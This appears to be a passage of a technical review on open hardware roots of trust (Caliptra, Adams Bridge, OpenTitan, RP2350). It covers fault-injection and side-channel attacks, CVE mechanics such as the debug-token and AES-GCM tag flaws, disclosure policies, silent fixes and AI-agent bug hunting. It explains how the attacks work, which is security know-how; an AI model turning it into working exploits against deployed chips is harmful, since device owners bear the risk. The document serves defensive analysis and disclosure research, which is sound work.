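Iskander and Kirah also examined one masked circuit, a 5,543-cell unit used for ML-KEM, the key-exchange scheme that Adams Bridge now supports. They found 363 wires that depended on both shares of a secret and proved 198 of them safe. They list the other 165 for the designers to review, since some may be harmless or deliberate. Their tool stopped without a result on the two largest ML-DSA modules after five hours each.

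The original attackers, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, propose a better defence in *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (2026). Their masked circuit is 12.1 times as fast as Caliptra's and uses 86.7% fewer FPGA logic cells. It showed no first-order leakage in more than a million traces.

#### A signature made of zeros

Saarinen also found a problem in how Adams Bridge checks signatures. To protect the result from glitches, the hardware returns 64 bytes instead of a yes or no, and the firmware compares them with 64 bytes of the signature. But if the hardware rejects a signature early, it returns 64 zero bytes, so a forged signature with zeros in the right place would match.

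Caliptra's developers had already added a firmware check for this in March 2025, but the hardware documentation did not list such a check as a requirement for other users of Adams Bridge. After Saarinen reported the problem, the security team promised in May to mention the rule in the ROM and firmware documentation. He noted that the new check seemed to have no glitch protection of its own, so one well-timed fault might bring the flaw back, but he had no suitable target to test this on. No published work on Adams Bridge reports an attack on a manufactured Caliptra chip.

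### The RP2350 prize challenge

Raspberry Pi's RP2350 is a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar. It has secure boot, one-time-programmable memory for secrets and glitch detectors, but it is not an open root of trust. The boot ROM's source, the RTL of its Hazard3 processor cores and a detailed datasheet are public, but the Arm cores, the one-time-programmable memory and most of the surrounding hardware are proprietary.

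In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Its *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, and the company paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

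| Attacker | What the attack targeted | Method | Fixed in revision A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Circuit that reads the security settings at start-up | Interrupting the memory's power supply | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Boot ROM's reboot function | Voltage glitch | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Boot ROM's signature check | Laser pulse | Yes |
| IOActive | Cells of the programmable memory | Imaging with an ion beam | No |
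| Hextree | Boot ROM code that locks the memory | Two electromagnetic pulses | Yes |

All five attacks require physical access. IOActive's attack was also incomplete, because it showed only whether at least one bit in each pair was a 1. The attackers later described their work together in a peer-reviewed paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues).

Two of the attacks succeeded because of details that a source reviewer could easily have missed. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that accepts a reboot command, but the function behind it did not check its input. Muench's glitch worked because the compiler happened to put the instructions in a vulnerable order, which the source does not show. Cullen's attack exploited a safety check. The start-up circuit regularly reads a known value to confirm that the power is stable. Cullen cut the power at the right moment to make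 the chip use that value as its security settings, which happen to allow debugging.

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to inject several faults in a row and how much laser attacks cost. Courdesses had built his own laser system on a limited budget.

An unclaimed prize does not show that a chip is secure. If Raspberry Pi had ended the contest at the original deadline, after one month, it could have announced that nobody had broken the chip, although all of these flaws were already in it.

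#### Revision A4 and the attack that followed

Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, A4, in July 2025. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes a new boot ROM that stops three of the attacks, changes to the circuitry around the programmable memory that stop Cullen's, and extra defences. The memory cells are unchanged, so the company advised customers to store secrets in a form that IOActive's method cannot read.

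Ledger Donjon, the research laboratory of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, published a successful attack on the revised chip, A4, a little over a year after its release. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (18 September 2026) describes how the laboratory's staff extracted a secret from the chip. They had turned on secure boot, permanently disabled debugging and set the glitch detectors to their highest sensitivity.

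The chip stores the permanent setting that disables debugging in eight places and takes a vote, so changing one copy has no effect. But trusted software can override the setting through a register, and two bits of that register are enough to give a debugger access to protected memory. The researchers used photon emission to find the register on the silicon, then set the two bits with laser pulses at two nearby points, without needing to change the permanent setting.

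The attack destroys the chip's packaging and needs about $250,000 of equipment. Few thieves would spend that to open one device, but the attack could be worthwhile if a manufacturer put the same key in every unit of a product.

A second contest offers another $20,000 prize for a practical side-channel attack on the AES software that decrypts firmware as the chip starts. Nobody had won after almost six months, so the organisers made the task easier by switching off the random ordering of operations. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. In its own tests, the company could distinguish a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not significantly narrow down an ordinary key.

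### Whether published source helped the attackers

The clearest case of source code helping a laser attack involves TROPIC01, an open secure element (a chip that protects keys) used in the Trezor Safe 7 hardware wallet. Its maker, Tropic Square, gave samples to Ledger Donjon for an audit that began in December 2025. By late January, the researchers had succeeded with a laser attack. *Ledger Donjon Discloses Vulnerability in Trezor TROPIC 01 Chip* reports that they used the published code to find the exact verification routine to disrupt, and that the attack could make the chip accept unsigned firmware.

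For the other attacks, the evidence varies.

| Attack | Did public source help? |
|---|---|
| Karabulut and Azarderakhsh on Adams Bridge | Yes. They ran the published RTL on their own board and used its structure to predict the power use. |
| Saarinen on Adams Bridge | Yes. He simulated the RTL and traced each leak to a named signal. |
| Fraunhofer AISEC on OpenTitan | The public test software did. The institute has not published which findings depended on the RTL. |
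| Muench, Courdesses and Hextree on the RP2350 | Probably, since the flaws were in published boot code, but Raspberry Pi's account does not say how they found them. |
| Cullen on the RP2350 | Not directly. The source of the circuit he attacked is not public. |
| IOActive on the RP2350 | No. The team read the memory cells physically. |
| Ledger Donjon on the RP2350 A4 | The datasheet did, because it documents the register that overrides the debug setting. |

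Publishing the design helped most with Adams Bridge, which researchers could run on an FPGA or in a simulator without obtaining a chip. They could also start before most of the companies adopting Caliptra 2.0 had manufactured anything, while the maintainers could still change the circuit. Ledger Donjon found its target in the RP2350 A4 attack with a datasheet and a microscope. Keeping the RTL private therefore did not stop a well-equipped laboratory, though it may have made the search slower and more expensive.

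## Disclosure rules and published advisories

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developers before the public, because attackers could use the details while device owners wait for a fix. The two sides observe an embargo, a period when neither makes the flaw public. For an open root of trust, several companies may need the warning, since each integrator signs and distributes its own firmware.

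### Reporting a flaw to OpenTitan

OpenTitan's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* applies to the hardware design, firmware, documentation and infrastructure. A report goes through these steps:

1. The finder emails the security team without giving any details, because this message is not encrypted.
2. A member of the team replies within three working days and sends a public encryption key. The finder can compare the key with a fingerprint in the project's repository, in case someone has tampered with the reply.
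3. The finder describes the flaw and its likely impact, explains how to reproduce it, and passes on any evidence that attackers are already using it. OpenTitan asks for encryption but does not insist on it.
4. The team investigates and keeps the finder informed.
5. Once the team has resolved the problem, OpenTitan publicly credits the finder, unless the finder prefers to stay anonymous.

Finders can instead send the details through GitHub's private reporting form and then email the team to say they have done so.

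OpenTitan asks people who find bugs not to publish them until the team has finished investigating, a fix or mitigation is in place, and users have had "a reasonable period" to apply it. It doesn't specify a number of days, which suits hardware because a workaround may take months to reach every product, but leaves the finder without a date after which publication is clearly acceptable. The embargo is only a request, so a finder can still publish earlier.

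OpenTitan's policy does not mention a bounty like the one Raspberry Pi paid for attacks on its RP2350. It also does not mention a list for giving chip companies early warning of flaws, although companies that help develop OpenTitan may hear of them anyway.

### lowRISC's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

lowRISC also has legal duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The law treats it as OpenTitan's "open-source software steward", an organisation that supports open software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. Since September 2026, lowRISC has had to notify the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in OpenTitan. It sends the notices to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

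| Deadline | What lowRISC must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any available mitigations |
| 14 days after a fix is available | A final report on the flaw, its root cause, its impact and the fix |

lowRISC counts itself as aware once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw. There must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has run code or gained access without permission. A laboratory attack does not trigger these deadlines, however serious it is, and neither does a bug that an auditor finds by reading the code. OpenTitan also mentions reporting severe security incidents, but it gives a timetable only for exploited flaws.

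lowRISC will probably have to send such notices only rarely. An attacker who has broken a root of trust may leave little evidence, because the owner relies on that same chip to report what the machine is running. The 14-day deadline also depends on there being a fix. If the flaw is in the boot ROM of a finished chip, there may never be one, and OpenTitan gives no other deadline for the final report. The notices go to the authorities, so the public may learn of an exploited flaw much later.

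### Caliptra issues its own CVE records

Caliptra is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it can issue CVE numbers itself. The CVE Program gave it responsibility for flaws in the project's own components, with the US non-profit MITRE as its supervising body.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can reserve a CVE number while a flaw is still secret, then write the public description, set the severity score and choose the publication date. Caliptra's security team can therefore prepare a record without sharing the details with an outside organisation. The drawback is that the project rates the severity of its own flaws. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) can add a separate assessment, but its *CVE-2026-6458 Detail* (2026) and *CVE-2026-11836 Detail* (2026) contain only Caliptra's scores.

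Running a CNA also takes work. In *Create a security policy*, OpenPRoT contributor wmaroneAMD (2026) asked whether the project should become a CNA too. A colleague with experience of Caliptra replied that the overhead would be "a step too far".

### What integrators learn before the public

In the same proposal, wmaroneAMD adapted Caliptra's security policy for OpenPRoT. The draft still has blanks where OpenPRoT's addresses should go, so its rules are probably close to Caliptra's.

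Under the draft, the security team acknowledges a report within two working days. If it accepts the report, it scores the flaw and assigns someone to fix it within seven calendar days. The team then creates a private copy of the repository and gives the finder access to review the fix before the flaw becomes public. OpenPRoT limits the embargo to 90 days from the report, with about 30 days for its own developers to write the fix and 60 for companies to update their products.

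During the embargo, the team warns integrators through a private mailing list. After triaging a flaw, it sends them the CVE number, the severity, the affected part of the system and a link to the private advisory. Once developers merge the fix, the team tells them which code change to apply and which older releases will also receive it. Recipients may use the information only to protect their own users, and the team removes anyone who repeatedly leaks it.

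The list starts with one contact from each project member. Other companies must obtain a trademark licence, provide a contact who answers within a week and have a publicly listed product based on the code. Read strictly, the last condition excludes a company that is still designing its first chip, even though it could still correct its hardware.

Developers merge the fix into the open repository before the advisory comes out, but they must not mention the CVE number or reveal that the change concerns security. Integrators can then apply the fix, but an attacker who watches the repository may work out what was wrong. For up to about 60 days, the embargo protects users only if attackers overlook the change. Attackers are now less likely to overlook it, because language models can often spot a bug by comparing two versions of the code, as they did in the OpenTitan contests. Real fixes may be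 harder to interpret, however.

### Four Caliptra advisories from 2026

Caliptra published the four records below between June and August 2026. All of them concern version 2.0 or later, which NCC Group's 2023 review did not cover.

| Record | Affected versions | Attacker's position | Severity | Finder | Reserved → published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | Runtime 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | Adjacent, high privileges | 7.2 | NVIDIA Offensive Security Research | 8 April → 23 June (76 days) |
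| CVE-2026-6458 | Runtime 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | Adjacent, low privileges | 5.1 | NVIDIA Offensive Security Research | 16 April → 23 June (68 days) |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Runtime 2.1.0 | Local, low privileges | 6.8 | Early version of MacDonald and colleagues' AI tool | 28 April → 22 July (85 days) |
| CVE-2026-11836 | ROM 2.0.0–2.0.2 and 2.1.0–2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | Local, high privileges | 1.8 | None named | 9 June → 4 August (56 days) |

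The attacker's position comes from the CVSS severity score. "Local" means the attacker already has some access to the machine, while "adjacent" means they can reach it through a nearby network or shared connection.

All four intervals are shorter than 90 days, but they start when Caliptra reserved each CVE number, which may be some time after the finder reported the bug. If Caliptra took more than five days after the report to reserve CVE-2026-7328, publication came more than 90 days after the report.

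#### CVE-2026-5818: a misread return value

The second microcontroller in Caliptra 2.0, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), runs the chip company's firmware. A "hitless" update replaces this firmware without interrupting the rest of the system. Caliptra is supposed to verify the new firmware first, but Caliptra (2026) reports that the Caliptra runtime checked a function's return value incorrectly, which let an attacker bypass the verification.

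The public record does not include the faulty code. A simple mistake of this type would be:

```
result = verify(new_firmware)
if result != ERROR:
    activate(new_firmware)
```

If *verify* returns ERROR when it cannot finish and REJECTED when the signature is wrong, this code would activate rejected firmware. A test with correctly signed firmware would run every line and pass, so an engineer would need to try an incorrectly signed image to find the mistake.

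The score is the highest of the four because unauthorised MCU firmware could do serious damage to the rest of the chip, even though the attacker needs high privileges and the attack works only under certain conditions. The attack is in scope because CHIPS Alliance includes attacks from firmware outside the root of trust in Caliptra's threat model, and that firmware often has high privileges.

#### CVE-2026-6458: an incomplete authentication tag

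AES-GCM is an encryption method that also produces a tag, a short value that reveals whether anyone has changed the encrypted message. To calculate the tag, the hardware combines the encrypted blocks *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on into a running value:

*y*ᵢ = (*y*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *c*ᵢ) · *H*, with *y*₀ = 0

Here *H* is a secret value derived from the key, and the dot is a special multiplication of 128-bit numbers. Finally, the hardware adds the message length and hides the result with another secret value to produce the tag. The tag can also protect unencrypted data, called additional authenticated data (AAD), such as a message header.

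Caliptra lets a caller send a long message in several parts, so the firmware has to save *y* between calls. Caliptra's *AES-256-GCM Authentication Tag Does Not Cover First Ciphertext Blocks* (2026) describes what went wrong when there was no AAD. The firmware did not save *y* after the first call. If that call handled the first *k* blocks, the next one in effect calculated

*y*ₖ₊₁ = (0 ⊕ *c*ₖ₊₁) · *H*

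and the first *k* blocks had no effect on the tag.

An attacker could exploit this without knowing the key. In AES-GCM, flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message. The attacker could therefore make chosen changes to the first part of a message, and the tag would still match if the recipient calculated it with the same faulty code.

A correct implementation would reject even the genuine message, because it would include the missing blocks when computing the tag. Comparing Caliptra's tag with another cryptographic library's should have exposed the bug, as long as the test used no AAD. A test that used the same faulty code to encrypt and decrypt the message could have passed.

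#### CVE-2026-7328: unchecked bus addresses

This flaw is the missing privilege and address check in Caliptra's runtime. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), it affects three commands when Caliptra runs in subsystem mode, which includes the MCU. One command requests a post-quantum signature from the identity service, another decrypts data directly from memory, and the third handles commands stored outside Caliptra's mailbox.

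Caliptra's description refers to a "privileged local attacker", which is hard to reconcile with a score based on low privileges being enough. Caliptra lists denial of service as the main effect and calls any further impact "integration-specific". MacDonald and colleagues also list arbitrary memory access as a consequence.

Both accounts may be right, because each integrator decides which memory Caliptra can reach over the bus. A bad address might only crash the service in one chip but point to sensitive data in another. An integrator would need to check its own memory map before relying on the score of 6.8.

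#### CVE-2026-11836: a debug token for the wrong device

Chip companies normally disable debugging before they ship a device, but they may need to re-enable it to investigate a fault. To allow this, the integrator runs a service that signs unlock tokens. The device issues a random 384-bit challenge, and the signed token must contain it, so nobody can reuse an old token. The token is also supposed to work on only one device.

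According to Caliptra's *Production Debug-Unlock Token Verification Missing Device Binding* (2026), the ROM and firmware did not enforce that last restriction. An attack would probably work like this:

1. The attacker has permission to request tokens for device A but wants to unlock device B.
2. The attacker obtains a fresh challenge from B.
3. The attacker asks the signing service for a token that names A but contains B's challenge.
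4. B accepts the token because the signature and challenge are valid, and it never checks which device the token names.

The attack requires access to the signing service and works only if both devices trust the same signing key, which explains the low score of 1.8. The flaw matters more to an integrator that uses one key for many devices and gives different technicians permission to unlock different ones. If every user of the service may already unlock every device, the flaw gives them little extra power.

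The firmware fix for the debug-token flaw was probably public about six weeks before Caliptra announced the flaw on 4 August. Caliptra lists runtime versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as fixing CVE-2026-5818 and CVE-2026-6458, whose records came out on 23 June, and the same versions also fix the debug-token flaw. Anyone who compared the old and new firmware could therefore have noticed the added check before the advisory. The ROM needed separate fixes, in versions 2.0.3 and 2.1.2.

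### Errors in copied records

Integrators often rely on scanners that read vulnerability databases, and some of these databases copied Caliptra's records incorrectly. The clearest example is *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software that converts CVE records into a format scanners can read. OSV's converter appears to have mixed up the ROM and firmware versions, and the entry lists 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as fixed. The firmware releases with those numbers are safe, but the ROM releases still have the flaw. A scanner that relied on this entry could miss both vulnerable ROMs.

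OSV's entry for CVE-2026-7328 contains a similar error. It lists the tag for ROM 2.1.0 as affected but omits the tag for runtime firmware 2.1.0, which contains the flaw.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) reports no vendor fix, but an AI-generated recommendation on the same page is to install the latest patched version. Caliptra's record gives no fixed version number, but MacDonald and colleagues count the bug among those the developers fixed in April 2026 or later. In all three cases, an integrator would find more reliable information in Caliptra's own advisory and code.

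### Who found the flaws, and what came later

The four records are weak evidence that publishing the code attracted outside help. NVIDIA's security team found two of the flaws, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Core* (2025) lists NVIDIA as one of the four founding companies that govern the project. NVIDIA could have examined the code even if the founders had shared it only among themselves. The tool that found CVE-2026-7328 also came from people close to the project. Most of its authors were then at Google, another founder, and one gives Caliptra as his affiliation. Nobody has publicly taken credit for finding the debug-token flaw.

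These finders still saw the code differently from the engineers who wrote it. NVIDIA's team specialises in attacking systems, and it found a wrong decision and a missing cryptographic step that ordinary tests had not caught. The records are therefore better evidence for shared review between companies, which a closed consortium could also organise, than for public review.

Caliptra (2026) published CVE-2026-11835 on the same day as CVE-2026-11836. It describes a ROM flaw that lets an attacker replace firmware after its verification. MacDonald and colleagues examined changes to Caliptra's core firmware up to 27 October 2026 and counted five CVEs among the bugs in release 2.1.0, all published between June and August. Their count matches the four records above plus CVE-2026-11835.

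Their count would not include flaws in the hardware or the MCU's firmware. CHIPS Alliance lists separate advisory pages for these and other parts of Caliptra, so an integrator who follows only the core firmware's page could miss a relevant warning.

### The lack of OpenTitan advisories

OpenTitan does not appear to have published any security advisories of its own, although researchers have found weaknesses in its fault protection, processor arrangement and mask generator. OpenTitan fixed many of these before production, when there were no customers to warn. The chip has also been on sale for less than a year.

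Some confirmed bugs are also under embargo. OpenTitan's maintainers accepted eight of MacDonald and colleagues' findings as security-relevant, three in ROM_EXT and five in the top-level hardware design. The researchers withheld the details in November 2026 because the projects were still working on fixes. Some of these bugs may not affect the chip now on sale, because the public code has changed since its tape-out. If any do, Google can learn about them as an OpenTitan developer and prepare an update for its own products without a public advisory.

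OpenTitan's policy promises to disclose the details of a vulnerability after the project has dealt with it, but does not commit the project to requesting a CVE number or publishing a formal advisory. The project could instead describe the flaw in release notes, where a customer who follows only vulnerability databases would not see it.

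## Bugs fixed in public without an advisory

OpenTitan's developers have fixed many security bugs in public, although the project does not appear to have published an advisory. OpenTitan and Caliptra both have a public issue tracker and commit log (the record of every change to the code), so researchers can search them for such bugs.

### Security bugs in OpenTitan's tracker

Ah-kiow and Tan (2024), in *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects*, collected bug reports from ten open processor and chip designs, up to 25 May 2023. They concentrated on OpenTitan because it accounted for 58% of the bugs and the other projects had too few for a separate analysis. Developers had labelled 516 of the 4,148 issues in OpenTitan's tracker as bugs, and 235 of those concerned the RTL. The researchers removed 65 because they could not find the fix or the report did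 not clearly describe a design error, which left 170.

They read each report, and the fix if the report was unclear, and asked whether the bug could harm confidentiality, integrity or availability under OpenTitan's threat model. If they could not identify a clear security effect, they counted the bug as functional. They classed 90 of the 170, or 52.9%, as security bugs. Some had more than one effect:

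| Effect | Security bugs | Share located in cryptographic blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 47 | 33% |
| Availability | 43 | 25% |
| Confidentiality | 34 | 46% |

The cryptographic blocks, such as AES and the key manager, had more security bugs than any other group. Ah-kiow and Tan did not adjust for the size of the blocks or for how closely engineers had tested them, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the designers were careless. A wrong result from the key manager is also almost always a security problem, whereas the same mistake in a serial port may only be a nuisance.

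Developers closed security bugs in 21.2 days on average and functional bugs in 35.6, although the security bugs needed more discussion. Ah-kiow and Tan take the faster closure as a sign that developers prioritized security bugs. That is plausible, but a few long-neglected functional bugs could account for much of the difference in the averages. Across both kinds of bug, 55% of fixes changed a single design file and 61% changed 30 lines or fewer.

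The study's data end about a month before OpenTitan froze the RTL for its first chip, so developers could correct these bugs before the chip was manufactured. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise against issuing CVE numbers for products that were never publicly available. The source code was public, but nobody could buy the chip, so the lack of advisories for these bugs is reasonable. This reasoning would not apply to a bug in the chips now in Chromebooks.

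The tracker may be less informative about those chips because OpenTitan now asks people not to report vulnerabilities through public issues. A researcher who repeated the study would probably miss some of the most serious reports.

### How far to trust the labels

Ah-kiow and Tan admit that their classification is subjective. They went through the bugs several times, but they do not report how often two people would have given a bug the same label. They counted unclear cases as functional, which lowers the total, but they also used a broad definition that raises it, because a bug that merely makes a block hang can count as a loss of availability.

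Such labels can vary a lot, even among experts judging their own project. MacDonald and colleagues report that pairs of Caliptra maintainers agreed about AI-generated findings only 51% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.04. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, since half of the disputed findings concerned the same two places in the code. Even so, the OpenTitan result is better read as "roughly half, under a broad definition" than as 52.9%.

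### Thirty-four bugs in one Caliptra release

For Caliptra, the best evidence is a list that MacDonald and colleagues compiled to test how many known bugs AI agents could find. They went through all 295 commits that developers added between release 2.1.0 of the core firmware, in March 2026, and 27 October 2026. The list contains the 34 security bugs that were already in the release and whose fixes developers merged after March, when the training data of the two main AI models ended.

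| Group | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published with a CVE | 5 | Firmware update that skips verification |
| Security bugs fixed without a CVE | 22 | Command that any caller can use |
| Hardening fixes, also without a CVE | 7 | Secret left in memory after use |

The advisories covered 5 of the 34 bugs, or about 15%. Excluding the hardening fixes, they covered 5 of 27, or about 19%.

The release contains 37,000 lines of code, so the list amounts to about 0.9 security-relevant bugs per thousand lines. The true figure must be higher, because the list leaves out bugs that nobody had fixed by late October. A high figure can also reflect how hard people looked, since a project that nobody examined would have a recorded density of zero. Several teams searched Caliptra's code in 2026.

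MacDonald and colleagues themselves selected the 29 bugs without CVEs from the commit log. The maintainers who judged the AI findings did not label this list blind, so a stricter reader might exclude some entries.

### Three fixes without a CVE

One of the 22 bugs concerns the signed tokens that re-enable debugging on a finished chip. The chip company stores the hash of its public key in write-once fuses so that the firmware can recognise a valid signature. If the fuses are blank, no key should work, but Caliptra's firmware could still accept an unlock request. A company that left the fuses blank to prevent anyone from debugging the chip might have been exposed. An attacker could not realistically find a key whose hash is all zeros, so the danger depends on how the request got through, which the one-line description in the list does not explain.

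Another bug affected attestation. A command called AUTHORIZE_AND_STASH checks another component's firmware against a list of approved hashes, then records its measurement. In simplified form, the code did this:

```
digest = hash(firmware in memory)
if digest is on the approved list:
    record(measurement supplied by the caller)
```

The last line should have recorded *digest*. Caliptra checked one value and recorded another, so a dishonest caller could load an approved but outdated version and have Caliptra report the current one. A remote customer relying on the attestation would not detect the outdated version.

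In a third case, the firmware failed to check who was calling SET_AUTH_MANIFEST, the command that installs the approved list. Only the most privileged callers are supposed to use this command. If the list also needs a valid signature, an unprivileged caller could not create a new list but might be able to reinstall an old one.

### Missing permissions and late changes

MacDonald and colleagues put 15 of the 34 bugs into four classes. The counts below come from the labels in their list, and they add up to 15 only if the authentication class includes two bugs labelled as spoofing.

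| Class | Bugs | With a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | 5 | 1 |
| Faulty authentication | 4 | 2 |
| Faulty check of a signature or authentication tag | 3 | 1 |
| Data changed between check and use | 3 | 1 |

These classes are common because this firmware mostly decides whom and what to trust. Caliptra's runtime has more than 100 commands, which callers send through a mailbox. The hardware controls access to the mailbox, but the firmware has to check for each command whether the caller may use it. Developers who include this check for most commands can still forget it for one. After proposing the fix for CVE-2026-7328, which added a missing check, they proposed three more fixes for the same omission in other commands, including one that activates new firmware and one that derives keys.

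The flaws in the last row arise because Caliptra shares memory with the processor it is supposed to check. In one, the firmware calculated the hash of a debug-unlock key while the key was still in the shared mailbox, so another component could replace the key after the check but before its use. The usual fix is to copy the data into private memory, then check and use only the copy. NCC Group had found a similar race in Caliptra's ROM in 2023.

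Thanks to Rust, only one of the 34 bugs is labelled as a read outside the intended data. In that bug, the firmware searched the whole fixed-size array holding the approved list instead of only the entries in use. Rust's bounds checks did not catch this because the unused entries are still inside the array.

### When a bug deserves a CVE

MacDonald and colleagues write that their definition of a security-relevant bug covers unfinished features and defence-in-depth checks "that do not warrant an advisory". This is easiest to accept for the seven hardening fixes, because four of them concern secrets that the firmware did not erase properly, and an attacker would need some other flaw to read them. The CVE Program also advises against treating a physical attack as a vulnerability unless the product has a feature that defends against it or claims to defend against it.

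The argument about unfinished features is weaker. Two of the 22 bugs are in OCP L.O.C.K., a scheme for managing the keys that encrypt storage drives. In one, Caliptra accepted all-zero secrets. Caliptra lists L.O.C.K. support as a feature of version 2.1, so an integrator could reasonably have assumed it was ready to use.

The CVE Program recommends that a project that issues its own CVE numbers publish a record if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk. When in doubt, the project should issue the number. This version of the recommendations took effect on 25 August 2026, after Caliptra had merged some of the fixes. The recommendations still fit Caliptra closely, because integrators distribute the firmware, so almost any real vulnerability requires someone else to act.

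The missing privilege checks are the hardest bugs to justify leaving without an advisory, because CVE-2026-7328 involved the same omission. That flaw also involved an unchecked memory address, which may have made it more serious, but without a public explanation, an integrator cannot know whether that is why it received an advisory. An integrator can now ask for one. If Caliptra refuses to issue a CVE number for a publicly disclosed flaw, or does not reply within 72 hours, the supervising body has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

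Advisories do create work for integrators. Thirty-four in about seven months would have been more than one a week, and each integrator would have had to work out whether each one mattered. Many minor notices could also make the firmware-update bypass easier to miss.

### What integrators miss

The lack of an advisory matters most to a company on an older version, because an integrator who installs every new release gets the fixes anyway. Caliptra maintains separate firmware branches for versions 1.x, 2.0 and 2.1, and a CVE record shows which of them a flaw affects. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818*, for instance, lists firmware 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0. The list of 34 bugs covers only 2.1.0. AUTHORIZE_AND_STASH and SET_AUTH_MANIFEST both date from version 1.2, so a company on 1.2 or 2.0 would have to read its own branch to find out whether it has the same bugs.

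The version numbers don't help much in identifying security fixes either. Caliptra's developers raise the firmware's security version number when they fix a security-critical problem, but the project lists it as zero for every release line.

Five of the 22 bugs are described as flaws in the ROM. A company about to send a chip for manufacture benefits most from hearing about these, because it cannot correct the ROM afterwards.

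These companies may not get a private warning about such bugs. Under OpenPRoT's version of Caliptra's policy, every issue the project considers a vulnerability gets a CVE number, a private warning to integrators, and a fix in the current long-term release and the two most recent releases. If Caliptra works the same way, a bug that maintainers class as an ordinary defect gets neither a public advisory nor a private warning, and nobody has promised to fix it in older versions.

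Evidence from ordinary software suggests that these delays could be long. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tracks 832 CVEs in libraries from Maven, a large collection of Java code. Developers had fixed 43% of them silently, meaning the fix had no link to information about the vulnerability. Of the 1,677 cases in which the researchers observed another project adopting a fixed version, 85% came after public disclosure. For silent fixes that were available before disclosure, the share was 88%.

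These figures do not prove that disclosure prompted the updates. Hasan and colleagues found that most projects picked up the fixes through routine updates, and only 7% of the update discussions they sampled mentioned the vulnerability. Projects that used an automatic tool to propose new versions took a median of 10 days, compared with 111 days for those without one. But updating a root of trust is harder than updating a Java library. A chip company has to test and sign the new firmware, then persuade its customers to install it, so it has more reason to wait until it knows that a fix matters for security.

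### What a public fix tells an attacker

Keeping quiet about a security fix is normal practice. *Fixseeker* (2025), a paper on detecting silent security fixes, explains that guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend that developers not mention security in commit messages. The Zephyr Project, which develops an operating system for small devices, has almost the same rule as OpenPRoT in its *Security Vulnerability Reporting*.

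An attacker can still read the change. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that generates exploits from security patches, warns that attackers may be able to build an exploit before defenders have enough information. Its survey of CVE patches found that 70% contained no test files. The other 30% may be more useful to an attacker, since a test for a bug often shows how to trigger it.

Exposure can begin even earlier if someone describes the bug in a public issue. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which attackers had more than 30 days to exploit such leaks for over half of the vulnerabilities. OpenTitan's average delay of 21 days was harmless while no chips were on sale, but the same delay would now matter to Chromebook owners if the bug affected their chip.

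Attackers have to find the security fixes among the ordinary changes. Ah-kiow and Tan found that security and functional fixes in OpenTitan changed similar kinds of statement, so a simple search for suspicious code would not separate them. Someone who understands the project can do better, because a change such as a new line that rejects unprivileged callers is easy to interpret. MacDonald and colleagues found 29 unadvertised fixes by reading the commit log. Their list gives the affected files and the public change that fixed each bug, which is as useful to an attacker with access to a server that still runs the old firmware as it is to an integrator.

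Silence about a bug makes sense during an embargo but is much harder to defend when the bug will never get an advisory, because integrators who rely on advisories won't learn about it even though attackers can find it in the commit log. For flaws too minor for a CVE, developers could list the fix and the affected versions in the release notes once the update is out, which would take much less work than a full advisory.

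## Automated audits by AI agents

MacDonald and colleagues compiled the 34 Caliptra bugs to test Mjolnir, a tool that uses AI agents to look for security flaws in root-of-trust code. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a code search or a test runner, and use the results to choose its next step. Mjolnir's developers ran it on code from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as new security-relevant bugs.

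AI agents had already found real flaws in ordinary software, but their usual methods are poorly suited to this code. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems confirmed bugs through crashes and automatic checks for memory errors, but a missing privilege check doesn't cause a crash or set off those checks.

Deliberate redundancy is another difficulty. The repeated checks in OpenTitan's ROM_EXT work roughly like this:

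```
switch state:
    case ALLOWED:
        if state != ALLOWED: halt()
        continue_boot()
```

In ordinary software, the second comparison would be pointless, since the program reaches that line only if the state is ALLOWED. An agent that doesn't know the comparison protects against glitches may report it as a mistake, and may also miss places where a developer forgot to include one.

Suspected flaws in Caliptra are also harder to test than usual. Most AI auditing tools attack a program through web requests, command-line arguments or files, but an attacker reaches Caliptra through mailbox commands and firmware images, which only the project's own simulators and test code can supply.

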